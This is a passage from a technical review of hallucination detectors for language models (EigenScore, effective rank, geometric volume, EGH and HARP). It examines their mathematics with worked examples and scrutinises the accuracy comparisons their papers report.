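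The paper then shows what clipping does to three repeated answers:

- Asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", the model first says Freddie Mercury every time. With clipping, one answer changes to Clare Torry, the correct singer, in a slightly different spelling. The score rises only to −2.38, so the detector still misses the error.
- Asked for the top five wine-producing states, the model first says California every time. With clipping, it also names Washington, New York and Michigan, and the detector flags the batch.
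- Asked "who are you in assassin's creed 4", the model first says Edward Kenway every time. With clipping, it also names other characters, and the detector flags the batch.

Chen and colleagues count the last two as successes because the dataset's reference answers are "Washington" and "third-person perspective". But California is the largest wine producer in the United States, and Edward Kenway is the character players control in that game. In both cases, clipping made the model's answers less consistent when its original answer was at least partly true, while the one clearly false answer went undetected.

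Across two models and two datasets, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. The gain depended on how the software set the clipping levels. When it used only the current input instead of the stored tokens, AUROC on CoQA fell to 78.1%, below the 79.3% without clipping. Clipping may work much like a slightly higher temperature, but Chen and colleagues tested temperature separately and report no comparison. The reasoning for clipping explains why answers would become more varied, but not why this would happen mainly to false answers.

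### Effective rank

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, start from the same material as EigenScore: ten answers and, in the main version, the last token's state at the middle layer. They then estimate how many different directions the vectors occupy. The calculation uses singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, without centring or α. Dividing each singular value σ by their total gives shares *p* that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

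$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Three identical unit vectors have one non-zero singular value and an effective rank of 1. If two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, the singular values are 1.41 and 1, the shares are 0.59 and 0.41, and the effective rank is 1.97. If all three are at right angles to each other, the effective rank is 3. Doubling the length of every vector leaves the shares unchanged, so the effective rank does not depend on the overall scale and there is no constant to tune.

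The ordinary rank counts directions regardless of size, so a tiny difference in wording counts as much as a contradiction. Wang and colleagues prove that the effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank. They say the two are equal only when the rank is 1 or when all the vectors have the same length and are at right angles. But their proof requires only that the non-zero singular values be equal, so five copies of one answer's vector and five of another, of the same length and at right angles to the first, also have an effective rank of exactly 2.

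Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers. This interpretation is too generous, partly because taking square roots gives minority answers extra weight. If nine answers coincide and the tenth is at right angles to them, the singular values are 3 and 1 and the effective rank is 1.75. The exponential of semantic entropy, which uses the shares 0.9 and 0.1 directly, is 1.38. Differences in wording raise the effective rank further. For the question about the Latin Mass, the printed eigenvalues give an effective rank of about 4.2, even though the ten answers name only two years.

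The method can also use states from several layers of each answer, but no choice of layers was consistently best. On average, its AUROC was less than one percentage point above EigenScore's for each of the three models tested. So EigenScore's dependence on length and α may do little harm to detection when one model answers similar questions. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to counting directions. Its detector also uses eigenvalues, and it worked better with a formula that emphasised how many of them were active than with one that emphasised their overall size.

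### Why one answer is not enough

Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated sampling. They computed a single answer's effective rank over every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was around 1.9 for almost any answer, and the AUROC was about 57%, barely better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting uncertainty into randomness in the generation process and the model's lack of knowledge. They argue that within one answer the randomness obscures the lack of knowledge, so a detector needs several answers. Their mathematics doesn't support that conclusion. They define lack of knowledge as variation between models with different plausible weights, but all ten answers come from one model with fixed weights. Sampling therefore measures the randomness in generation, which their theory treats as noise. A simpler explanation is that a model without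 the relevant knowledge spreads its probability over several answers, and repeated sampling reveals them. Wang and colleagues call their own analysis heuristic.

Other researchers apply similar algebra to the tokens of one answer. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) describes the "hidden score", an earlier measure that takes the log-determinant of the matrix of similarities between an answer's tokens. *D-Score* (2026) counts the singular values that exceed a set fraction of the largest one. Multiplying all the hidden states by a constant changes the hidden score but not the D-Score. Both scores describe the variety within one answer rather than disagreement between answers.

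### Geometric volume

EigenScore and effective rank need access to the model's hidden states, which companies with closed models do not provide. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the text of the answers. It samples twenty answers at temperature 1 and passes them to a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into one vector. *Semantic Volume* also works from text.

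Phillips and colleagues scale the vectors to length one and keep the 15 directions in which they vary most. Archetypal analysis then finds 16 extreme points, or archetypes. Each archetype is a weighted average of answers, and the method chooses them so that weighted averages of the archetypes reproduce the answers as closely as possible. Geometric volume is the logarithm of the volume of the smallest dent-free shape that contains the archetypes, known as their convex hull, divided by the number of dimensions. For *m* + 1 archetypes in *m* dimensions,

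$$\text{Vol} = \frac{1}{m!}\sqrt{\det(D^{\top} D)}$$

where the columns of *D* are the differences between the first archetype and each of the others. Using differences removes whatever all the answers have in common, which EigenScore's centring fails to do.

For the three-vector example, the hull is a triangle whose corners are the tips of the vectors:

| Measure | Source of the vectors | All identical | Two identical, one at right angles | All at right angles |
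|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | The model's hidden states | −4.24 | −2.07 | 0.00 |
| Effective rank | The model's hidden states | 1 | 1.97 | 3 |
| Hull area, before the logarithm | A separate encoder's vectors for the text | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

The area is zero in the middle case because two of the corners coincide. Likewise, in 15 dimensions the hull has no volume unless the twenty answers include at least sixteen different ones, and short factual questions often produce fewer. Measuring such a hull in fewer dimensions would mean comparing lengths with areas, and the middle case, with a length of 1.41, would then score above the last. Phillips and colleagues exclude these cases from their theorem by assuming that no archetype lies in the flat space through the others. Their software evidently handles them in some way, since they report AUROCs of 75–82% on TriviaQA.

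By the theorem, the entropy of any distribution inside a hull is at most the logarithm of the hull's volume, with equality when the distribution is uniform. The actual entropy can be far below this limit. A hull depends on where the answers lie and hardly at all on how many lie at each place, so one stray answer among twenty can enlarge it about as much as an even split would.

Phillips and colleagues also prove that their hull gives a tighter limit than the slanted box used in *Semantic Volume*. The box has *m*! times the volume of the hull when both use the same edges. In their main tests *m* is always 15, so this factor adds the same constant to every score and cannot change the ranking. If geometric volume detects more errors, something else must be the reason, perhaps the archetypes or the removal of what the answers share.

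A separate encoder may also fail to distinguish true answers from false ones. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that sentence encoders learn to place texts close together when they share vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not the texts are true. In one example, tax rules that a person invented for an American retirement account have a vector near that of the correct answer because both use the same financial terms. Marín also predicts that "Sydney" and "Canberra" lie in indistinguishable directions from the question about Australia's capital. If so, a batch of answers split between the two cities might spread little more than a batch of paraphrases. Marín calls this prediction a working hypothesis and did not test measures that compare sampled answers.

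EigenScore and effective rank give one score to the whole batch, but the method of Phillips and colleagues can also rank the answers within it. An answer's "geometric suspicion" is high if it is far from its five nearest neighbours, far from the batch's average, or dependent on archetypes that the other answers rarely use. The system can then replace the model's default answer with the least suspicious one. When the default answer was wrong, about half of the batches contained at least one correct answer. But the ranking favours the majority, so the correct answers looked suspicious in batches where more than three quarters of the answers were hallucinations.

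## Reading the part of the state that barely affects the next word: the theory of HARP

Unlike EigenScore and its successors, HARP scores a single answer, and it looks in that answer's hidden states for information that never reaches the text. Junjie Hu and colleagues start from an analogy with people, who reason first and then put only part of their reasoning into words. They propose that a model's last hidden state likewise has one part that determines the next token and another that holds traces of the reasoning behind it. The unembedding matrix nearly discards the second part when it turns the state into token scores. If the reasoning went wrong, that part may show it even though the text reads smoothly.

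### Splitting the state in two

HARP finds the discarded part from the weights of the unembedding matrix alone, without any answers or labels. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, one for each of the *d* dimensions of the hidden state:

$$W_{\text{unemb}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each *v*<sub>i</sub> is a direction in the space of hidden states, at right angles to all the others. Each *u*<sub>i</sub> is a pattern of changes in the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The singular value σ<sub>i</sub> is the exchange rate between them: moving the state one unit along *v*<sub>i</sub> changes the scores by σ<sub>i</sub> times the pattern *u*<sub>i</sub>. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of direction *v*<sub>i</sub> in a hidden state *h*, then

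$$W_{\text{unemb}} \cdot h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i a_i u_i$$

A direction whose singular value is zero adds nothing to this sum, however much of it the state contains. In the ideal version of the theory, these directions make up the "reasoning subspace" and the others make up the "semantic subspace". Singular values are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Hu and colleagues rank the directions by singular value and call the top 95% semantic and the remaining 5% reasoning. They justify the cut with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, under which keeping the *k* pieces with the largest singular values gives the closest match to the original matrix possible with *k* pieces, as measured by the squared differences between entries.

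Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers and its vocabulary has only two tokens, "Canberra" and "Sydney". The score for "Canberra" is 2 times the first number, and the score for "Sydney" is 0.01 times the second. The singular values are then 2 and 0.01.

| Hidden state | Score for "Canberra" | Score for "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.01 | 88.0% |
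| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.01 | 49.8% |
| (1, 11) | 2 | 0.11 | 86.9% |

A step of 1 along the first direction turns a confident prediction into a 50/50 one, while a step of 10 along the second changes the probability by about one percentage point. HARP would keep only the number for the second direction, so its classifier would receive 1 in the first two cases and 11 in the third. The classifier could easily separate the first state from the third, although both lead to nearly the same prediction.

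### From token scores to an answer's score

For a real model, HARP puts the directions with the smallest singular values into a matrix *V*<sub>R</sub>. It then computes *V*<sub>R</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*h* for each token, which gives one number per direction. The two-layer probe, with 1,024 hidden units, turns these numbers into a token score, and the answer's score is the highest token score.

Hu and colleagues tried between 32 and 1,024 directions and found that 256 worked best for detection. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) re-tested HARP with its released software in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* and describe the same procedure, with 256 directions taken from the final layer. That is 7.1% of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 6.3% of the 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The paper and the abstract that Hu and colleagues published with the ICLR version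 both give the figure as about 5%, which would be 179 and 205 directions. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that detection results, rather than any property of the matrix, set the boundary between "semantic" and "reasoning" in the working detector.

Discarding the other directions makes the classifier much smaller. With 256 inputs it has about 264,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 3.7 million if it received Qwen's whole state. A smaller network is less able to memorise its training examples, so the projection could help even if the theory behind it were wrong. But Hu and colleagues report that the same number of randomly chosen directions did much worse, so size can't be the whole explanation.

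Taking the highest score also lets HARP point to a token, such as "Shanghai" in the earlier example, even though the labels only mark whole answers. In training, the highest token score has to match the answer's label, so the network learns to give at least one token of a hallucinated answer a high score and every token of a correct answer a low one. But a long answer has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token of a correct answer had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the detector would wrongly flag 18% of correct twenty-token answers and 63% of correct hundred-token answers. Real token scores are not independent, but false alarms still become more likely as answers get longer.

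### How little these directions affect the next word

A direction is guaranteed to have no effect only when its singular value is exactly zero. Otherwise its effect is σ<sub>i</sub> times *a*<sub>i</sub>, so whether it is negligible depends on how small the singular value is and how much of that direction the state contains.

The smallest singular values are larger than the two-dimensional example suggests. Hu and colleagues describe the last 5% as markedly smaller than the rest and say the loss from dropping them can be safely ignored. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured them in ten models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B. The mean squared singular value in the bottom 5% was 31–41% of the mean over all directions, and neighbouring values at the boundary differed by less than 0.3%, so there was no gap there.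 Xu first adjusted the matrix for the model's final rescaling step and removed shifts that affect all tokens equally, so these figures are not exactly those of HARP's matrix, but they are far from the example's ratio of 200 to 1.

The states also have large components in these directions. When Xu used HARP's version of the matrix, the bottom 5% of directions accounted for 24% of the squared length of the average state in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only the matrix, not the states the model multiplies by it.

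Hu and colleagues checked the combined effect directly. They removed the "reasoning" part from the last hidden state and recomputed the scores. They report that the tokens that were most likely before the removal kept their top ranks, and they take this as confirmation that the split is sound. They do not report the effect of removing equally large random parts, so it is hard to judge how special the result is.

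Xu repeated the check on LLaMA-3.1-8B, comparing HARP's removal with random removals of the same length. The original top token stayed first in 47% of texts after HARP's removal and 68% after the random ones. HARP's removal therefore displaced the top token more often than random removals did, which is the opposite of what HARP's theory predicts. In the two Qwen3 models, the top token rarely stayed first after either kind of removal. It stayed first slightly more often after HARP's (15–16% of texts against 5–13%), but when it fell, it tended to fall much further. In Qwen3-8B, its median rank was 37,732 after HARP's removal and 1,110 after the random ones.

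Both sets of results may be right. Xu tested the prediction after 128 tokens of ordinary web text, where several continuations are often plausible. HARP used question answering, where the top token may be far enough ahead to stay on top despite a sizeable disturbance. The two also used different Qwen models. But the results rule out a general rule that the directions with the smallest singular values hardly matter for the next word.

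Xu's explanation is that a singular value counts every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction depends on the few plausible tokens. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely to follow "She poured the milk into the", and no other token has a realistic chance. If a change in the state raises the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowers that of "glass" by 0.5, the probability of "cup" rises from 50% to 73%. Yet the total size of the change is tiny, because it affects only two of the 128,256 scores in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Adding 0.5 to every score would be a much larger change by the same measure, but it would not alter any probability.

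In most of Xu's tests, the bottom 5% of directions held several times their proportional share of the difference between the two leading tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. HARP's classifier might therefore be detecting how the model chose between close competitors. A close choice is a reasonable warning sign of hallucination, so the detector could work well for a reason almost opposite to the one HARP gives. Xu did not test hallucination detection, so this explanation remains a guess.

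### Do these directions hold reasoning?

Even if removing these directions never changed a prediction, that would not show that they contain reasoning, since removing random noise along a direction with a singular value of zero would not change predictions either. The name "reasoning subspace" comes from an analogy with human thought, and nothing in the decomposition supports it. The decomposition also does not show that reasoning is absent from the other 95% of directions, since a direction that affects the next word can also carry information about whether the answer is sound.

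HARP's use of the last layer is also a problem. In a standard language model, that layer's output goes only to the final rescaling step and the unembedding matrix, and later tokens draw on states from earlier in the stack. So whatever the unembedding matrix discards is never used again. The discarded part could be left over from earlier reasoning, and a detector could still use it, but it can't support the later steps of an argument. HARP's algebra requires the last layer, although middle layers proved more informative for EigenScore and for a detector that Sharma and colleagues developed.

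Hu and colleagues support their reading with two further observations. The first is that the main direction of Qwen's hidden states lies mostly in the semantic subspace in the first three layers and shifts towards the reasoning subspace in the last three. However, they calculate this direction without subtracting the average state, so it probably reflects what all the states have in common, whether the answer is correct or false.

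The second is a demonstration with an invented city. Asked for the capital of "Epsilon", a Qwen model replied that it was probably Kaiyuan. Hu and colleagues then removed 8 to 64 of the reasoning directions from one layer at a time. At layers 22 and 23, the model mostly said that it lacked the information to answer. At the first two layers the results were mixed, and one reply made Epsilon the capital of the European Union. The demonstration shows that these directions can influence the text when later layers still have access to them. But it covers only one question and includes no comparison against random directions. It also fits the theory awkwardly, because one would expect removing the model's reasoning to make the answer worse, whereas the answers at layers 22 and 23 were mostly more honest.

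Other research has found more mundane functions for these directions. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the bottom 5% in LLaMA-2. The hypothesis was similar to HARP's: the model might store long-range information there to keep it from interfering with next-word prediction. Cancedda found instead that the directions mainly support attention sinks. The parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens must distribute a fixed amount of attention, and when nothing is relevant they put most of it on the first token, where it does little harm. A large vector in the bottom 5% marks that token.

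To test this, Cancedda swapped the bottom-5% components between different texts, which left the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text. Prediction error did not jump as it had when the components were deleted. If the components had held reasoning about each text, swapping them should have damaged the predictions considerably. This evidence does not apply directly to HARP, because the sink operates in earlier layers and the model removes it near the end, while HARP scores the final states of the answer's tokens.

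A more relevant function is controlling confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies units in the last layer that add large vectors almost entirely along the directions with the smallest singular values. These units act through the final rescaling step, which brings every state to a similar length before it reaches the unembedding matrix. The larger the component along the discarded directions, the more the rescaling shrinks the rest of the state.

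In the two-dimensional example, moving the state from (1, 1) to (1, 11) barely changed the prediction because the state wasn't rescaled. If the model first shrinks the second state to the length of the first, the state becomes about (0.13, 1.41) and the probability of "Canberra" falls from 88% to 56%, though "Canberra" is still the top token.

Stolfo and colleagues found such units in GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and several other models. Fixing a unit's output at its average value changed the model's confidence considerably but rarely changed its top token. A later study, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), supports the explanation. In versions of GPT-2 retrained to work without the rescaling step, the same units remained, but disabling them barely changed the model's prediction error.

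This gives HARP's classifier a useful signal that has little to do with reasoning. If the model lowers its confidence by adding to the discarded directions, the amount it adds is a sign of doubt, and the classifier receives exactly those directions. This doesn't make HARP worse at detecting doubtful answers, but it weakens the case that HARP can catch mistakes the model repeats in every sample, because a model that is confidently wrong may not add to those directions.

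## The accuracy their authors reported against sampling-based detectors

A detector can work well even if the theory behind it is weak, and the papers that introduced these methods all report accuracy tests. EigenScore, effective rank and geometric volume can be compared directly with semantic entropy because all four are label-free. EGH and HARP are trained, usually on answers from the same dataset as the test questions, so if they outperform semantic entropy, that training may explain part of the difference.

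### EigenScore

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, three open models from 2022 and 2023. They used CoQA and SQuAD, which supply a passage to answer from, and TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which require the model to answer from memory. The main baselines were lexical similarity, perplexity and length-normalised entropy. Perplexity averages the negative log probability of each token in one answer, so unlikely wording gives a high score. Length-normalised entropy averages the same quantity over all the sampled answers.

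These are the AUROCs (%) for LLaMA-7B when vector similarity to the reference decides which answers are correct:

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 68.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 83.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |

EigenScore had a clear lead on the two datasets with passages and a smaller one on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, perplexity did slightly better, even though it uses only one answer. Chen and colleagues point out that TriviaQA answers usually have only one or two words, so a simple average over tokens works well. With the other two models, EigenScore again came first on three datasets and perplexity came first on TriviaQA.

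The size of EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity depends on how answers are labeled as correct. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, the lead was 5.6 points in the table above, 3.0 points when the labels were based on ROUGE-L, and 6.9 points when only an exact match with the reference counted as correct.

Part of the lead also comes from feature clipping, which the table includes for EigenScore but not for the baselines. Any sampling-based detector can use clipping, and on CoQA it raised lexical similarity's AUROC from 74.8% to 76.6%. EigenScore led lexical similarity on CoQA by 4.5 points when neither method used clipping and by 3.8 points when both did. Lexical similarity gained slightly more from clipping than EigenScore did in all four combinations of model and dataset that Chen and colleagues tried.

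Semantic entropy is missing from these main tests. An appendix compares it with EigenScore on CoQA only:

| Detector | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 63.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | 70.2 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| EigenScore | 71.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 |

Chen and colleagues reported a substantial lead of 6 to 9 points over semantic entropy, but they copied the semantic entropy scores from a 2023 paper by Duan and colleagues and tried to match that paper's settings. They ran SelfCheckGPT themselves, but used the BERTScore variant, which was the weakest of the five variants at finding inaccurate sentences when Manakul and colleagues compared them.

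EigenScore's AUROC for OPT-6.7B on CoQA also differs between the main tests (76.5%) and the appendix (71.9%), although both used ten answers. With ROUGE-L labels, it is 77.5% in both, so the appendix probably used a different similarity test to decide which answers were correct.

### Effective rank and geometric volume

Wang and colleagues ran semantic entropy, EigenScore and their own effective rank under the same conditions, which makes for a cleaner comparison. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. The datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The average AUROCs (%) over the four were:

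| Detector | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 61.6 | 65.7 | 63.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.9 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| EigenScore | 76.2 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Effective rank | 76.4 | 75.5 | 77.7 |

EigenScore no longer has a large lead over semantic entropy. The two differ by at most 0.3 points, and semantic entropy is ahead on Mistral-7B. EigenScore may still have a real advantage on CoQA, which was not tested, but these results don't suggest a general one.

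Effective rank came first in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but on average it beat semantic entropy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Its largest lead was 2.5 points, on BioASQ with the 13B model. On SQuAD, semantic entropy did better with two of the three models, and Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden states reflect uncertainty less consistently when the task is to understand a passage. Small changes in the set-up matter more than the choice between these detectors. Sampling fifteen answers instead of ten raised effective rank's AUROC on BioASQ with the 7B model from 84.5% to 87.2%, and raised semantic entropy's by almost as much.

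Phillips and colleagues compared geometric volume with semantic entropy on two closed models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two open ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. The five datasets were TriviaQA, ScienceQA, the medical sets MedicalQA and K-QA, and CLAMBER, which tests whether a detector identifies ambiguous questions rather than false answers.

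Geometric volume had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, or 10 of 16 without CLAMBER. Nearly all of its advantage was on the two OpenAI models, where it won nine comparisons out of ten. On the two open models it won four out of ten. The TriviaQA results (AUROC, %) show the same split:

| Detector | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
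| Asking the model | 65.8 | 68.2 | 86.0 | 58.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.3 | 75.6 | 84.2 | 76.9 |
| Semantic volume | 74.4 | 74.9 | 80.8 | 72.7 |
| Geometric volume | 76.7 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 75.4 |

The largest gap on a test of false answers was on K-QA with GPT-4o mini, where geometric volume scored 67.7% and semantic entropy scored 50.5%, no better than guessing. This gap is hard to interpret because semantic entropy's score had a standard deviation of 5.7 points over the three runs.

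The results are clearer against semantic volume, the method most similar to geometric volume. Geometric volume did better in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other, so its changes to the geometry do seem to help. But asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true, which uses no geometry, beat geometric volume in six combinations. On ScienceQA with GPT-4o mini, for example, it scored 77.6% to geometric volume's 68.8%.

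### EGH

A developer who already has labels can compare a trained detector with semantic entropy to see whether training is worthwhile. Determining whether the gain comes from the labels or from the particular features the detector uses requires comparing it with another detector trained on the same labels.

The EGH paper includes one. Hu and colleagues compared EGH with SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, which classifies a text from its hidden states without subtracting anything or computing gradients. Most of the tests used HaluEval. Three of its four parts pair a correct text with a hallucinated one, for question answering, dialogue and summaries, so guessing gets about half of them right. The fourth has ChatGPT's replies to general requests. Correctness comes from the labels supplied with the benchmark. For each part, Hu and colleagues trained a separate EGH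 classifier on 10% of the data and tested it on the rest. The results are accuracies (%) rather than AUROCs:

| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 63.03 | 67.82 | 61.74 | 86.01 |
| text-davinci-003, asked directly | 49.65 | 68.37 | 48.10 | 87.05 |
| SAPLMA on LLaMA-2-7B | 95.31 | 73.59 | 93.68 | 79.23 |
| EGH on OPT-6.7B | 96.26 | 74.96 | 92.23 | 81.46 |
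| EGH on LLaMA-2-7B | 97.19 | 77.10 | 95.08 | 83.01 |

Most of EGH's advantage over ChatGPT comes from training. On question answering, SAPLMA was already 32 points ahead of ChatGPT, and EGH added about two more. On the same model, EGH led SAPLMA by 1.4 to 3.8 points across the four parts of HaluEval. Later re-tests found faults in HaluEval that make scores this high less impressive.

In a further test on the dialogue part, EGH's accuracy was 76.5% with only the difference between the hidden states and 74.2% with only the gradient. The best mixture of the two reached 77.4%, which is 0.9 points higher than with the difference alone.

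On general requests, both directly prompted models in the table were more accurate than EGH, which was right 83.0% of the time. A detector that never flagged anything would also beat EGH, at 83.7%, because so few of these replies contain hallucinations.

Semantic entropy was not a baseline in any of these tests, although Kuhn and colleagues had published it the year before. Hu and colleagues compared EGH with SelfCheckGPT, the only sampling-based detector in their paper, on Manakul and colleagues' human-labelled sentences from biographical passages written by GPT-3. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the detector's threshold changes. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that the detector flags. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of inaccurate sentences, about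 73% here, so even weak detectors score high.

| Detector | PR-AUC (%) | In EGH's comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | No |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, multiple-choice questions | 84.26 | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, word frequency | 85.63 | Yes |
| EGH, trained on HaluEval | 87.23 | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, combination | 87.33 | Yes |
| GPT-3's probability for the least likely token | 87.51 | No |
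| EGH, trained on 10% of these sentences | 89.82 | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 92.50 | No |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | No |

EGH beat the combined version of SelfCheckGPT by 2.5 points after training on about 190 of these sentences, and scored almost the same as it when trained only on HaluEval. But Hu and colleagues did not include the two best variants of SelfCheckGPT in their comparison, possibly because they worked from an early version of the SelfCheckGPT paper. Both variants scored higher than EGH without using any labelled hallucinations. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because EGH's exclude the sentences used for training, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about three points.

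EGH still did well for a method that processes GPT-3's text with another model. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B's token probabilities in place of GPT-3's, their best PR-AUC was 80.9%. EGH scored higher with a model less than a quarter of the size, though it was trained on labeled examples.

The last test used HADES, a dataset in which annotators marked whether particular words in a text are hallucinated. Manakul and colleagues note that its errors, which come from altering factual texts, may not resemble a language model's own mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained EGH on top of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three older and much smaller models, and compared it with the dataset's standard classifiers built on the same models. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.0% with BERT, from 71.0% to 72.6% with RoBERTa and from 70.6% to 71.3% with GPT-2. On a validation set of 1,000 examples, EGH therefore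 classified between 7 and 18 more examples correctly.

### HARP

HARP's reported results are much stronger. Hu and colleagues tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with labels from their combined ROUGE-L and BLEURT rule. The datasets were TriviaQA, TyDiQA, NQ Open (a version of Natural Questions) and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite the model to repeat common misconceptions. The strongest competitor on several of them was HaloScope, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2024. It looks for directions associated with hallucination in the hidden states of unlabelled answers, and then trains a classifier on the result. The AUROCs (%) were:

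| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | HaloScope | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 83.1 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| Qwen, NQ Open | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 64.4 | 60.0 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA | 30.5 | 68.6 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 88.4 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 76.3 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA, NQ Open | 50.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 89.4 |
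| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 71.4 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 70.6 | 88.5 |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA | 53.4 | 62.2 | 82.4 | 53.3 | 86.6 |

Two further baselines, lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy, never came second. HARP came first everywhere, by 4.2 to 26.7 points. Hu and colleagues highlight its 7.5-point lead over HaloScope on TriviaQA in their ICLR 2026 abstract.

If the model repeats its misconceptions in every sample, labels should help most on TruthfulQA. The results fit that expectation, as the sampling-based detectors did poorly there and EigenScore did worse than guessing on LLaMA. But the test did not separate repeated errors from others, so it doesn't show directly that HARP detects the repeated ones.

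None of the baselines was trained on the same labelled answers as HARP. The closest comparison is a test in which Hu and colleagues trained HARP's classifier on different features. On NQ Open with Qwen, the AUROC was 62.9% with unprojected hidden states cut down to the same number of values, 67.6% with randomly chosen directions, and 84.0% with HARP's directions. Both weaker versions were trained on the labels and still did worse than perplexity, which uses none, so labels alone don't explain HARP's results. But neither weaker version received the whole hidden state, as an ordinary probe would. HARP's scores may also be partly due to an unusual split of the data into training and test questions, which independent re-tests have since examined.

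*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ordinary trained detectors on the same LLaMA model and introduces TSV, which adds a learned vector to the hidden states to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. With full labels, SAPLMA reached 83.7% on TriviaQA and 78.2% on TruthfulQA, while TSV reached 87.2% and 85.5%. Against TSV, HARP's lead on LLaMA would shrink from 16.6 points to 5.7 on TriviaQA and from 17.1 to 3.0 on TruthfulQA, but would still be 11.4 points on NQ Open. These comparisons are rough because the two papers used different test questions and rules for correctness.

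### The same baseline in different papers

HARP's table has the same problem. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and NQ Open, all 18 baseline scores match those of Park and colleagues to the decimal, so Hu and colleagues almost certainly copied them. Park and colleagues labelled answers by BLEURT alone and tested on a random quarter of the questions, so HARP's scores and the baselines' scores come from different sets of labelled answers. HARP's table also omits the strongest competitors in Park and colleagues' table. On TriviaQA these include SelfCheckGPT, which scored 80.2%, well ahead of both semantic entropy and EigenScore.

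The baseline scores for Qwen differ between the two papers, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope scores 81.3% in Park and colleagues' table and 63.0% in HARP's. On TriviaQA, perplexity scores 50.2% in Park and colleagues' table and 83.1% in HARP's. Park and colleagues list the model as Qwen-2.5-7B and the HARP paper lists it as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so they may have used different versions. The labels and test questions also differ.

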